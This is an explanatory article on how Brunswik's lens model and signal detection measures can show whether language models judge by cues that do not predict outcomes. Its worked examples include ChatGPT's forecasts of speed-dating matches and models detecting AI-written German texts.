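# Do language models judge by cues that do not predict the outcome, and how can one tell?

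## What does it mean to judge by a cue that does not predict the outcome?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. People ask these models to judge things that the text doesn't state directly: whether two strangers will want to meet again, whether a speaker is lying, whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. The model has to rely on features of the material it is given, or cues, and some of these have no connection with the truth. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human judges since the 1940s, and their terms apply to models with little change.

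Suppose a judge reads the transcript of a first date and predicts that the couple will exchange phone numbers because both of them sound certain ("really", "of course"). If, over several hundred dates, couples who talk like this exchange numbers exactly as often as couples who don't, listening for certainty doesn't help the judge predict the outcome. The judge will still sometimes be right, because some confident couples do exchange numbers. Language models can make this mistake too. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT gave real speed dates better odds when the speakers used more words of certainty, although these words had practically no relation to who matched.

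### Cues, outcomes and Brunswik's lens

A cue is an observable feature of the material, such as words of certainty. The outcome, which psychologists call the criterion, is the fact being judged, such as whether the two people in the dating example exchanged numbers. It is known independently of the judge. Cue validity is the strength of the relation between cue and outcome, and cue use, or cue utilisation, is the strength of the relation between cue and judgement. Accuracy is the agreement between judgements and outcomes. Researchers usually express all three as correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In the dating example, cue use is positive and cue validity is zero.

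The psychologist Egon Brunswik drew these relations as one diagram, the lens model, which he set out most fully in a 1956 book. The outcome is on the left, the judgement is on the right, and a column of cues stands between them like a lens seen from the side. Lines connect the outcome to the cues, because a state of the world leaves traces, and more lines connect the cues to the judgement, but none connects the outcome directly to the judgement. The lines on the left represent the cues' validities, and those on the right represent how the judge uses the cues.

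Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain the scheme with a court deciding on bail, which must predict whether a defendant will abscond. The court can look at age, offence and ties to the community. Weak ties may well predict absconding, but there are exceptions in both directions, such as defendants who turn up for trial without a permanent address or abscond despite a settled home. Cues also overlap, so a court without information on community ties may go by age if it believes the two are connected. Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a probabilistic relation between what reaches the senses and the object in the world. Many psychologists have since used that phrase to mean how far an experiment generalises, so "cue validity" is the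 safer term.

Cue use in this sense is only a correlation between the cue and the judgement. If speakers who sound certain also talk more, a judge who responds only to the length of the conversation will seem to use certainty. Whether a cue correlates with the judgement, whether it causes the judgement and whether it predicts the outcome are separate questions. To show causation, an experiment has to change the cue and keep everything else the same.

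### How a language model gives a judgement

With a language model as the judge, the right-hand side of the lens begins with a prompt, typically the text to be judged followed by a request for a verdict. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), passes them through several dozen layers of computation and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers can ask for a rating, say from 1 to 9, or compare the probabilities of the possible answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the probabilities of the German words for "human" and "AI". This method can reveal differences that the answer alone does not show. If a model gives "human" 90% and "AI" 10% for one text, and 70% and 30% for another, it answers "human" both times but ranks the second text as more AI-like.

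Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and continues with stages that reward the answers people or other AI systems prefer. A base model and its post-trained version can use the same cue differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

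### Five kinds of cue

Cues fall into five kinds, depending on their validity and their use. The example below is a letting agent who reads letters from would-be tenants and predicts who will pay the rent on time. All the correlations are invented.

| Cue in the letter | Agent's use | Validity | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a steady income | +.40 | +.30 | used and valid |
| Polished, formal style | +.35 | .00 | used but invalid |
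| Many questions about the lease | −.30 | +.20 | used in reverse |
| Long stay at the last address | .00 | +.30 | valid but missed |
| Arrived on a Tuesday | .00 | .00 | neither used nor valid |

In this invented town, people who ask about the lease are careful and pay their rent, but the agent takes them for troublemakers, so their questions are a reversed cue. The polished style is an invalid cue, and the long stay is a missed cue.

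These errors reduce accuracy by different amounts. If the agent judged by income alone, its accuracy would be .30. If it gave equal weight to income and polish, and the cues were unrelated to one another (a simplifying assumption), accuracy would fall to .21, because half of the variation in its judgements would have nothing to do with rent. If it used the questions instead of polish, but counted them the wrong way round, accuracy would fall to .07. If it paired income with the cue it missed, accuracy would rise to .42.

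Real cues are seldom clearly valid or invalid. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) gave 34 experienced nurses and 63 students 25 cases from hospital records and asked which patients were at risk of acute deterioration. When the cases were presented on paper, the typical participant gave body temperature about 15% of the weight, although the records justified about 5%, and gave level of consciousness 25%, although the records justified 30%. Participants therefore relied too much on temperature, but it did have some predictive value. The measure also ignores whether each weight is positive or negative, so it would not distinguish a cue used in reverse from one used well.

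A missed cue can be one that the judge identifies when asked but gives no weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed 13 language models scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other and one had the better track record. They asked each model which source had been more reliable and, separately, which account it supported, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no net effect on which account it supported. GPT-6 Sol also recognised the more reliable source, but it switched its support every time the records were swapped. The disputes had no correct answer, so the experiment measures the cue's influence on the models' judgments, not the accuracy of those judgments.

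### Other ways to be wrong

Poor accuracy does not by itself point to invalid cues. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) splits forecasters' performance into parts that include how predictable the environment is, how well the forecaster matches the environment, how reliably the forecaster takes in and processes information, and bias. Only a poor match means that the forecaster is using the wrong cues.

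A general lean towards one answer is the fault most easily mistaken for judging by a cue that does not predict the outcome. In a pilot test by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages were written by students or by AI. Each model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages under any of five prompts, although two of the four had written those messages. The models look equally poor on these verdicts, but their confidence ratings differ. Across pairs of one AI message and one human message, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the AI message as more AI-like in 69 to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 20 to 34%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models leaned towards "human", but only GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A lean cannot produce that, because it shifts the ratings of all texts by the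 same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, calls the ability to order cases correctly sensitivity. Sensitivity reliably below chance means that the judge treats evidence for one answer as evidence for the other, at least for the texts at hand.

Random inconsistency is a different problem from relying on an invalid cue. Many chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings on different runs. Matz and colleagues measured an agreement of .74 among three runs of ChatGPT, where 1 would mean identical ratings. This noise weakens the relation between the judgement and every cue, valid or not. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging several runs, but averaging doesn't remove the reliance on an invalid cue and may make it easier to see.

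Some outcomes can't be predicted from any available cue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet* describes how Joel and her colleagues gave a machine-learning program more than 100 questionnaire measures collected before a round of speed dates. The program could predict who would generally like others and be liked, but not which two people would like each other. A judge who can't predict those matches from the same questionnaires may not be at fault.

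A 1954 study of clinicians shows why a judge's accuracy should be compared with the best accuracy the cues allow. A student of Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist who first applied the lens model outside perception, had ten clinicians estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test and compared the estimates with IQ scores. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) gives the clinicians' median accuracy as .47, almost equal to the .48 reached by the best weighted sum of the four most valid cues. When the clinicians also had the patients' spoken answers, their accuracy rose to .64. Some of them still relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones, so accuracy alone does not show whether a judge uses cues well.

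### Validity belongs to a setting

Dhami and colleagues explain that Brunswik defined a cue's validity for a population of cases, and the same cue may have a different or even opposite validity in another population. For example, Laubrock scored three collections of German texts for formality and compared the AI texts with the human ones. Among textbook summaries, the AI text was more formal in 70% of random pairs, but among newspaper segments and among chat messages it was more formal in only about 40%. A judge that takes formal writing as a sign of AI would therefore do well on the summaries and worse than chance on the other two collections.

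Whether a cue predicts the outcome depends on the set of cases. When experimenters build artificial cases in which every feature occurs equally often with every other, they break up combinations that exist in the world, and a cue may lose its validity only because of how they built the set. Someone who relies on that cue makes an error in the experiment but might make none in ordinary life. Likewise, the finding that certainty did not predict matching comes from undergraduates at one American university in 2007, and it might not hold for couples in their forties.

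### What can serve as an outcome

All of this requires knowing the outcome, and often nobody does. Researchers then describe only the right-hand side of the lens, which is how the judge weighs the cues. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond considered this the most widely used version of the model. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens in a related way, to examine whether language models and organisations weigh the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. A close match shows that the model decides as the organisation does, but not that either decides well.

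Other studies compare judgements with an expert's opinion or a human rating instead of the outcome. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, reviewed 31 studies and marked those that used a subjective standard. In one, 13 physicians assessed the severity of heart failure, and their judgements were compared with those of a single other physician; the correlation was .62. In another, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and their judgements were compared with how many months the patients went on to live; the correlation was −.001. The two tasks differ too much for the choice of standard to explain the whole gap. Still, the .62 measures agreement between doctors, and doctors who share a mistaken belief about a symptom will agree because of it, making the symptom look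 like a valid cue.

Using an actual event as the outcome avoids that circularity, though not always entirely. Yang and Thompson counted a patient as at risk if the patient had died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive care. Death is plainly an event, but admission to intensive care is partly a decision by staff, who look at the same vital signs that the nurses saw. This could make those signs appear more valid than they are. Bail outcomes are incomplete for a different reason. Only released defendants can abscond, so the records cannot show what those in custody would have done.

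## How is cue use measured against outcomes?

Researchers measure how a judge uses cues by analysing the same cases twice, relating the cues once to the outcome and once to the judgement. A difference between the two analyses can mean that the judge misuses a cue, but several measurement flaws also produce such a difference.

### From cases to two regressions

Measuring cue use against outcomes requires a set of cases whose outcomes are known. The cases should come from the population that the conclusion is about, which is why Yang and Thompson drew their 25 patients at random from a series of 673. They should also include both kinds of outcome. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which the participant has seen all 25 faces before. Someone who answers "yes" to every face scores 100%, whether their memory is perfect or they remember nothing. Similarly,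 if a model sees only AI-written texts and calls them all AI, its perfect score doesn't show whether it can tell them from human-written texts.

Next, someone scores every case on every cue, without looking at the outcomes or the judgements. A program can do most of this for texts. Laubrock used one to score chat messages on 34 properties, such as length, readability and word frequency, along with features, such as dashes, that students had named as typical of AI.

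Then the judge rates the cases, preferably on a graded scale. Laubrock, for example, compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answer words. The order of the options in a prompt can sway a model, so Laubrock asked about every text in both orders and averaged the results. Laubrock also excluded conditions from the statistical tests when the two words together received less than 30% of the probability, because some models put little on either word.

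The simplest analysis correlates each cue with the outcome to measure its validity, and with the judgement to measure its use. A fuller analysis fits two linear regressions, each of which finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to a target. The target is the outcome in the first regression, which gives the best linear forecast possible from these cues, and the judgement in the second, which gives a formula that approximates the judge's judgements.

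### The lens model equation

Four numbers from the two regressions determine the judge's accuracy:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

L. R. Tucker published this version in 1964. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) used it to pool results from 259 judgement tasks.

Re is the correlation between the outcome and its best weighted sum of cues, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from those cues. Rs is the same correlation for the judgement, and lens-model studies call it consistency. The matching index, G, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the cues have the same relative weights in both sums, and negative if the judgement's sum tends to rank the cases in the opposite order to the outcome's. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgement that the weighted sums don't explain.

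The equation follows from regressing the outcome and the judgement on the same cues, with both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each regression splits its variable into a prediction and a leftover. The leftovers don't correlate with any of the cues, so they don't correlate with either prediction. The correlation between judgement and outcome is therefore the sum of two products. The first comes from the predictions, which have standard deviations of Re and Rs and correlate at G. The second comes from the leftovers, which have standard deviations of √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²) and correlate at C.

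Rs can be low because the judge answers the same case differently on different days, or because the judge responds steadily to something the formula leaves out, such as an unlisted cue or a particular combination of cues. These two causes are easier to tell apart in a language model than in a person. When Laubrock recomputed one model's answer scores on a different type of processor, the new scores correlated above .998 with the first set. If a model with such repeatable scores has a low Rs, the formula is leaving out something the model responds to.

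Karelaia and Hogarth explain that C differs from zero when the analysis omits a cue or when judges use cues nonlinearly. An omitted cue has this effect only if it both influences the judge and helps predict the outcome. If a language model responds to an omitted cue unrelated to the outcome, Rs falls and C stays near zero.

None of the four numbers measures whether a judge generally rates too high or too low. Adding two points to every rating leaves G, Rs and accuracy unchanged.

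### A worked example

Suppose Re is .40, Rs is .80 and C is 0. The last column shows how accurate the judge would be if it applied the same weights with perfect consistency (Rs = 1).

| Matching index (G) | Accuracy | Accuracy if perfectly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .32 | .40 |
| .50 | .16 | .20 |
| −.50 | −.16 | −.20 |

The best possible accuracy with these cues is .40, so the judge with G = .50, whose accuracy is .16, falls short by .24. Correcting its weights would raise its accuracy to .32, and making it consistent as well would add the remaining .08, so wrong weights account for two thirds of the shortfall and inconsistency for one third. Wrong weights account for most of the shortfall whichever is corrected first, but the exact split depends on the order because the terms multiply. If the judge became consistent first, its accuracy would rise by only .04, and correcting the weights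 would then add .20.

For the judge with G = −.50, greater consistency makes the judgments worse, because the judge applies the wrong weights more reliably. This matters for language models because they often label more consistently than people do, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) points out. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which two small models scored each response in a set three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores correlated less with human ratings than Qwen's did. Human ratings are not outcomes, but the result shows that a model can score consistently and still score poorly.

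Negative values of G also occur in practice. Across the models that judged Laubrock's chat messages, G ran from −.61 to +.37.

The equation can be applied cue by cue to the letting agent in the previous section's invented example. If the cues are unrelated to one another and C is 0, accuracy is the sum of each cue's use multiplied by its validity. Income contributes .40 × .30 = .12, and the questions about the lease contribute −.30 × .20 = −.06. The polished style contributes nothing because it has no validity, and the long stay contributes nothing because the agent ignores it. The agent's accuracy is therefore .06, although the best weighted sum of the same cues would reach .47. In the equation, Re is .47, Rs is .61 and G is only .21.

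### Outcomes with two classes

Whether a couple matched, a speaker lied or an AI wrote a text is a yes-or-no fact, which limits how high a correlation with it can be. If half the cases are positive and the judge's scores follow a bell curve, a judge who ranks every positive case above every negative one reaches a correlation of only about .80. If one case in ten is positive, the maximum falls to about .58. The maximum can be lower still when the judgements are also yes-or-no. If half the cases are positive and the judge says "yes" to only a tenth of all cases, the correlation cannot exceed .33, even if every "yes" is right.

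The area under the curve (AUC), a measure from signal detection theory, does not have this ceiling. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A value of .5 means the judge does no better than guessing, 1 means it orders every pair correctly, and a value below .5 means it tends to order them the wrong way round. The measure gets its name because this probability equals the area under a plot of hits against false alarms at every possible threshold.

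Sensitivity, d', expresses the same ordering as a distance:

d' = √2·z(AUC)

The function z turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If each class of texts has bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, d' is the distance between the two averages. The factor √2 is needed because the AUC is based on comparing two texts, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2. For an AUC of .30, z is −.524, so d' is about −.74. An AUC of .70 gives a d' of about +.74, and .50 gives 0.

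A bias towards one answer cannot push this d' below zero, because it shifts every text's score by the same amount and so does not change the AUC. A judge that cannot tell the classes apart has a d' of zero, however strong its bias.

Percentage correct depends partly on how readily a judge gives one answer over the other. Laubrock's chat collection contained 239 AI messages and 61 human ones, so a judge that always answered "human" would be right 20% of the time without reversing any cue. Wixted describes two people who took a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first called 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old", and the second did so for 98% and 50%. Both had a d' of about 2, but the first scored 84% correct and the second 74%, because the second was readier to say "old".

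Response bias can distort d' more when researchers have only yes-or-no answers and compute it from the rates of hits and false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that d' computed this way is free of response bias only if both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. Suppose that human texts average 0 on a model's AI scale with a standard deviation of 2, and AI texts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is .54, slightly better than guessing. If the model says "AI" only above a score of 2, it flags 16% of the human texts and 4% of the AI texts, and the d' from these rates is −.80. Because a strong lean toward answering "human" can make d' negative in this way, a claim that a model reverses the evidence should rest on graded scores.

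Stanislaw and Todorov note that negative values can also come from sampling error or from confusion about which response means what. If the whole confidence interval is below zero, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can check for confusion by giving the model some obvious cases in the same answer format.

### Why use normally exceeds validity

A cue is not necessarily overused when it correlates more strongly with the judgement than with the outcome. Outcomes usually depend on much that the cues don't capture, whereas a judge may follow the cues closely. In the worked example, Re is .40 and Rs is .80. Even a judge with perfect weights would then use every cue at twice its validity, because each cue's correlation with the judgement is larger by the ratio Rs/Re. A cue with a validity of .15 would have a use of .30.

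The letting agent's ratio is .61 to .47, or about 1.3. Income has a validity of .30, so a well-matched agent with the same consistency would use it at .39, which is almost exactly what this agent does at .40. The agent's error is using the polished style at .35, because its validity is zero and a well-matched agent would not use it at all.

The pattern across cues therefore matters, not the size of any one gap. Yang and Thompson compared patterns by dividing each cue's correlation by the sum of all the cues' correlations, separately for the judgements and the outcomes. Dividing the signed correlations by Rs and Re instead would also keep the direction of each cue.

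Another method is to correlate the column of uses with the column of validities, but the result depends on the arbitrary choice of which direction to score each cue. A researcher can score the same feature as confidence or as hesitancy, and switching changes the cue's sign in both columns, which can change the correlation. G stays the same because the regression weights change sign along with the cue.

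### Overlapping and missing cues

The judge described earlier responds only to the length of a conversation but seems to use words of certainty. If length correlates at .80 with the judgement and at .60 with certainty, certainty will correlate at .48 with the judgement. A regression that contains both cues correctly gives certainty a weight of zero. But when two cues are nearly identical, regression weights become unstable, and changing a few cases can move most of the weight from one cue to the other. Reporting the correlations alongside the weights helps, as does merging cues that measure nearly the same thing.

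Overlap between cues also affects G. If only certainty predicts the outcome and the judge uses only length, G is .60, and the judge gets credit for a cue it doesn't use. *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) examines this kind of matching mathematically, and Karelaia and Hogarth cite it as a warning about interpreting G. They found little sign of this problem in their own data, but many of those studies used unrelated cues, whereas features of ordinary text overlap heavily.

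Judges may also switch between overlapping cues, relying on one in some cases and another in others. A regression cannot represent this switching because it gives each judge one set of weights for all cases. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, also note that when the effects of cues do not simply add up, the importance of a single cue may be hard or impossible to determine.

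If a model responds to a feature that isn't on the list of cues, any listed cue that correlates with that feature will seem to matter. Researchers can check how much a list misses by training a classifier on all the words of the texts and seeing whether it predicts the outcome better than the listed cues do. Laubrock made this comparison on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Fifteen chosen cues predicted which reviews were genuine with a cross-validated Re of .55, which corresponds to a d' of roughly 1.3, while a classifier trained on word frequencies reached a d' of 2.44. The texts evidently contained a good deal of information that the fifteen cues missed.

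### Noise, chance and repeated cases

Noise in a cue's scores weakens the cue's correlations with both the outcome and the judgement. If only half the variation in the scores is real, a true validity of .30 will show up as about .21, and a useful cue may look worthless. A regression can also attribute part of the cue's effect to an overlapping cue with cleaner scores. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) did this in a study of generic statements, such as "tigers have stripes". Each model judged how acceptable the statements were, and rated how common the property was in the category and how strongly it pointed to that category. Human acceptance depends on these two factors in combination. Averaging each rating across a group of models made the combined effect stronger in five of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and significant in three.

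Researchers can also correct the correlations for noise afterwards. In their 2013 meta-analysis, Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for noise and for outcomes that had been split into yes and no. The corrections raised the values of the lens-model components and made the studies' results more alike, so some of the disagreement between studies had come from how they measured things. The size of such a correction depends on the estimate of the noise, which may be poor.

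Testing many cues produces chance findings. Testing 34 cues against both the outcome and the judgement takes 68 tests, and at the usual 5% level three or four would be significant even if no cue mattered. Two standard remedies are the Holm procedure, which limits the risk of making even one false claim, and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims among those made. Laubrock applied both to comparisons of models before and after post-training. With 18 comparisons, Holm requires the smallest p-value to be below .05/18, or about .003, the next below .05/17, and so on.

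Regressions on many cues also fit chance patterns in the sample. With 300 texts, 34 columns of random numbers would give an Re of about .34. Cross-validation corrects for this by fitting the weights on part of the data and testing them on the rest. For the chat messages, Laubrock's Re was .56 when calculated on the same texts used to fit the weights, and .40 under cross-validation.

The cases should also be independent, but they are often related. One person may appear in several speed dates, and one article may supply several extracts. Laubrock's 300 chat messages belong to 61 groups, each containing a student's message and its AI counterparts on the same topic. Treating them as 300 separate cases would make the results look too certain. Laubrock therefore kept each group whole, both in cross-validation and in the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.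 This doesn't help much when there are few groups. The newspaper collection had 103 segments from 14 articles, and Laubrock warns that its intervals are probably still too narrow.

A cue's validity is estimated from cases with known outcomes, so adding judges does not make the estimate more precise. The 97 participants in Yang and Thompson's study nominally made 2,425 judgements, but these covered only 25 patients. If a cue's validity in 25 cases is .30, the 95% interval runs from −.11 to .62. Running a model a hundred times on the same texts does not narrow that interval.

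Averaging over judges can hide differences between them. If one language model uses a cue in the right direction and another uses it in the wrong direction, their average use may be close to zero even though both use the cue. Karelaia and Hogarth had to rely on averages because few studies reported individual results. They recommend multilevel statistical models, which estimate the general pattern and the differences between judges together.

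### Sorting cues by significance

Researchers often call a cue invalid if its correlation with the judgement (its use) is statistically significant and its correlation with the outcome (its validity) is not. This rule can give different labels to cues that hardly differ. With 100 cases, a use of .25 is significant and a validity of .15 is not, yet the gap between them is well within sampling error, and it is normal for use to be somewhat above validity. The labels also depend on the size of the study. With 1,000 cases, a validity of .07 would be significant and the cue would count as valid, although it would be of little help in predicting the outcome.

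It is better to give an interval for each correlation and to test the difference between use and validity directly, after allowing for the ratio of Rs to Re. To call a cue invalid, researchers should be able to rule out any validity large enough to matter. With 100 cases, an observed validity of .02 has an interval from −.18 to .22, which is too wide to do this. With 1,000 cases, the interval runs from −.04 to .08, which comes much closer to showing that the cue is useless. To call a cue reversed, researchers need the interval for use to lie entirely on one side of zero and the interval for validity entirely on the other.

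Equivalence tests formalize this idea. They test whether a difference is smaller than a limit set in advance, rather than whether a difference exists. He and colleagues used one to test whether a language model could replace a human annotator without changing how well the group agreed. The model passed on a set of film ratings and failed on a set of political fact-checks. The failure means only that the test did not show the model was close enough to the human annotators, not that it showed the model was different.

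### Correlation and cause

None of these methods shows that a cue caused an answer. Laubrock makes this reservation about the chat messages, where many of the 34 properties are correlated. A model that seems to treat long words as a sign of AI may be reacting to the topic or the tone, and a regression can only separate explanations that someone has scored. Only an experiment that adds or removes the cue can show whether it caused the answer.

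## Which cues did ChatGPT use to predict speed-dating matches?

In 2007, 187 undergraduates at an American university went on four-minute speed dates. Afterward, each said which partners they would like to exchange contact details with, and a pair matched if both said yes. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on an outside judge's opinion. In 2024, Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT transcripts of 964 of these dates and asked it to predict the matches. They then compared the cues that correlated with its predictions to those that correlated with real matches. Daters matched after 23% of the dates.

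### The models and the human judges

"ChatGPT" here means gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The second model was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the date for removing gpt-4-0613 from OpenAI's API.

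The study came out as a preprint in June 2024 and was revised in April 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer models. *Love First, Know Later* (2025), the closest later work, has a model play both daters and then asks for a compatibility score from 0 to 10. The scoring prompt lists what to consider, including communication quality and signs of mutual attraction. Because the conversations are simulated and the prompt specifies the cues, the results can't show which cues a newer model would use to judge real dates.

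Matz and colleagues told each model that two people were meeting for the first time on a speed date and asked for five ratings from 1 to 9. The main one was how likely the two were to say "yes" to each other and exchange contact information. The other four were how much they liked each other, how much they had in common, how similar their personalities were and how much of a real connection they felt. The researchers asked three times about every date and averaged the answers.

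One group of people read 500 of the transcripts and answered the same questions. Another group watched video recordings, which also capture looks, gestures and tone of voice. The daters had rated each other at the end of the date.

The comparison isn't quite even, and if anything it puts the viewers and the daters at a disadvantage. The models and the readers rated each couple as a unit, whereas the viewers and the daters rated individuals, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. A couple rated 9 and 1 gets the same average as a couple rated 5 and 5, although the first couple has little chance of a match.

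### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table gives each judge's correlation with actual matching. The last column converts that correlation into an AUC, assuming the ratings are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups.

| Judge | Correlation with matching | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The daters | .50 | 83% |
| Viewers of the videos | .31 | 71% |
| Readers of the transcripts | .13 | 59% |
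| ChatGPT | .12 | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | .07 | 55% |

When 23% of dates end in a match, bell-shaped ratings can correlate with matching at about .72 at most. ChatGPT's correlation is far below that and not far above what guessing would give.

Matz and colleagues describe ChatGPT as on par with the readers. The two figures are close but imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about .06 to .18 for ChatGPT and from .04 to .21 for the readers, who judged fewer dates. The readers' ratings were also much noisier. On the question about exchanging contact details, agreement was .49 among readers and .80 among ChatGPT's three runs. If those agreement figures describe the averaged ratings, the readers would have reached about .19 without the noise, and ChatGPT about .13.

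The readers judged the daters' feelings better than ChatGPT did, even though their ratings were noisy. The average correlation with what the daters reported was .33 for the readers and .46 for the viewers. ChatGPT's correlations were between .13 and .23.

ChatGPT's forecast added predictive information beyond the daters' own ratings. In a regression that already included the daters' stated intentions, ChatGPT's forecast had a coefficient of .19 (standard error .09, p = .03), while the readers' forecast had a coefficient of .03 (standard error .16). Matz and colleagues infer that ChatGPT picked up social cues that neither the daters nor the readers had access to. These numbers are weak evidence for that inference, because the difference between the two coefficients, .16, is no larger than the standard error of the readers' coefficient alone.

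In the supplement, the readers' forecasts correlated at .27 with the daters' intentions, which correlated at .50 with matching. If the readers had detected only those intentions, their accuracy would have been .27 × .50, or about .135, which is what it was. ChatGPT's forecasts correlated at .13 with the daters' intentions, so the same calculation gives .065, about half of its actual accuracy. Its forecasts therefore tracked those intentions less closely than the readers' did, and roughly half of its small success came from something else. ChatGPT's forecasts no longer contributed significantly when the researchers included both human groups' forecasts in the same analysis.

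ChatGPT and Claude did not agree closely. The main text gives the average correlation between their ratings as .71, but the correlations in the supplement's table range from .27 to .47, with .40 for the forecast of a match. Claude's average agreement with itself across runs is also .71, so that figure may have been reported as the correlation between the models by mistake. At .40, the models agreed with each other only slightly more than ChatGPT agreed with the human readers (.34). The published cue tables cover only ChatGPT and may not describe Claude.

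### Counting words in 117 categories

To find the cues, Matz and colleagues ran the transcripts through LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that measures how much of a text falls under each of its word lists. It produced 117 scores per date. Most are for word lists such as pronouns, money or sadness, but some are for punctuation marks, total word count or composite measures such as "analytical thinking".

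Word lists are a crude measure. "Not good" can count as both a negation and a positive word. The list for certitude includes "really", so a student who keeps replying "Oh, really?" scores high on certitude even though the reply doesn't express certainty.

The researchers correlated each score with ChatGPT's forecast (use) and with actual matching (validity). They published the figures for the fifteen categories ChatGPT used most, and this table shows ten of them.

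| Category | Typical words | Use by ChatGPT | Use by human judges | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | not, no, never | −.29 | −.06 | +.09 |
| Positive tone | good, well, new, love | +.28 | +.19 | +.05 |
| Positive emotion | good, love, happy, hope | +.20 | +.31 | +.09 |
| Word count | all words | +.20 | +.36 | +.13 |
| Auxiliary verbs | is, was, be, have | −.18 | −.12 | +.06 |
| Analytical thinking | (composite score) | +.16 | +.02 | −.07 |
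| Present focus | is, are, I'm, can | −.15 | −.14 | +.02 |
| Common verbs | is, was, be, have | −.15 | −.06 | +.09 |
| Third person plural | they, their, them | −.15 | −.01 | +.06 |
| Certitude | really, actually, of course | +.14 | +.08 | −.003 |

Certitude is the clearest example of an invalid cue. Its validity is almost exactly zero, and with 964 dates the interval runs from about −.07 to +.06, which rules out a relation of any practical size. It is also a minor cue, since its correlation of .14 with ChatGPT's forecasts corresponds to about 2% of their variation. Nobody has tested whether adding or removing words of certainty changes the forecasts, and the correlation may be due to other words, because people who say "really" a lot may also say "good" a lot.

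Positive tone matters more, because ChatGPT's forecasts followed it almost as closely as any category, yet its validity of .05 ranks 44th among the 117 categories. It is normal for a cue's use to be well above its validity, but ChatGPT's relative use of the cues was also off. Its forecasts followed positive tone more closely than the number of words, which had more than twice the validity. The human judges followed the number of words more closely than positive tone.

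Word count had a validity of .13, so counting words alone would have predicted matches as well as ChatGPT or the readers did. All the dates lasted four minutes, so a higher count means the two people said more in the same time.

Negations are a reversed cue, and the one most strongly correlated with ChatGPT's forecasts. ChatGPT gave worse forecasts for dates with more words like "no" and "not", even though those dates ended in slightly more matches. Teasing could explain the extra matches, since people who enjoy each other's company contradict each other for fun, but the word counts can't confirm this.

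These categories overlap, so a single habit of speech can show up as several errors. The word "is" appears among the examples for auxiliary verbs, common verbs and present focus, and "good" appears among those for positive tone and positive emotion.

### The line between valid and invalid

Matz and colleagues also sorted the categories by statistical significance. Five were significantly related to both the forecasts and the matches, in the same direction: positive emotion, emotion in general, word count, social behaviours and technology. Twenty, including certitude and positive tone, were related only to the forecasts, which makes them invalid cues in the sense used here. Twelve, including references to money, were related only to the matches, so ChatGPT missed them. References to money were among the strongest predictors, and couples who talked about money matched less often.

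With 964 cases, a correlation has to be at least about .063 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Positive emotion correlates with matching at .09 and positive tone at .05, so the first is classed as a valid cue and the second as an invalid one, even though their word lists overlap. The confidence interval runs from .03 to .15 for positive emotion and from −.01 to .11 for positive tone. These results are consistent with a small positive correlation for both cues, so they don't show that only one of them predicts matching.

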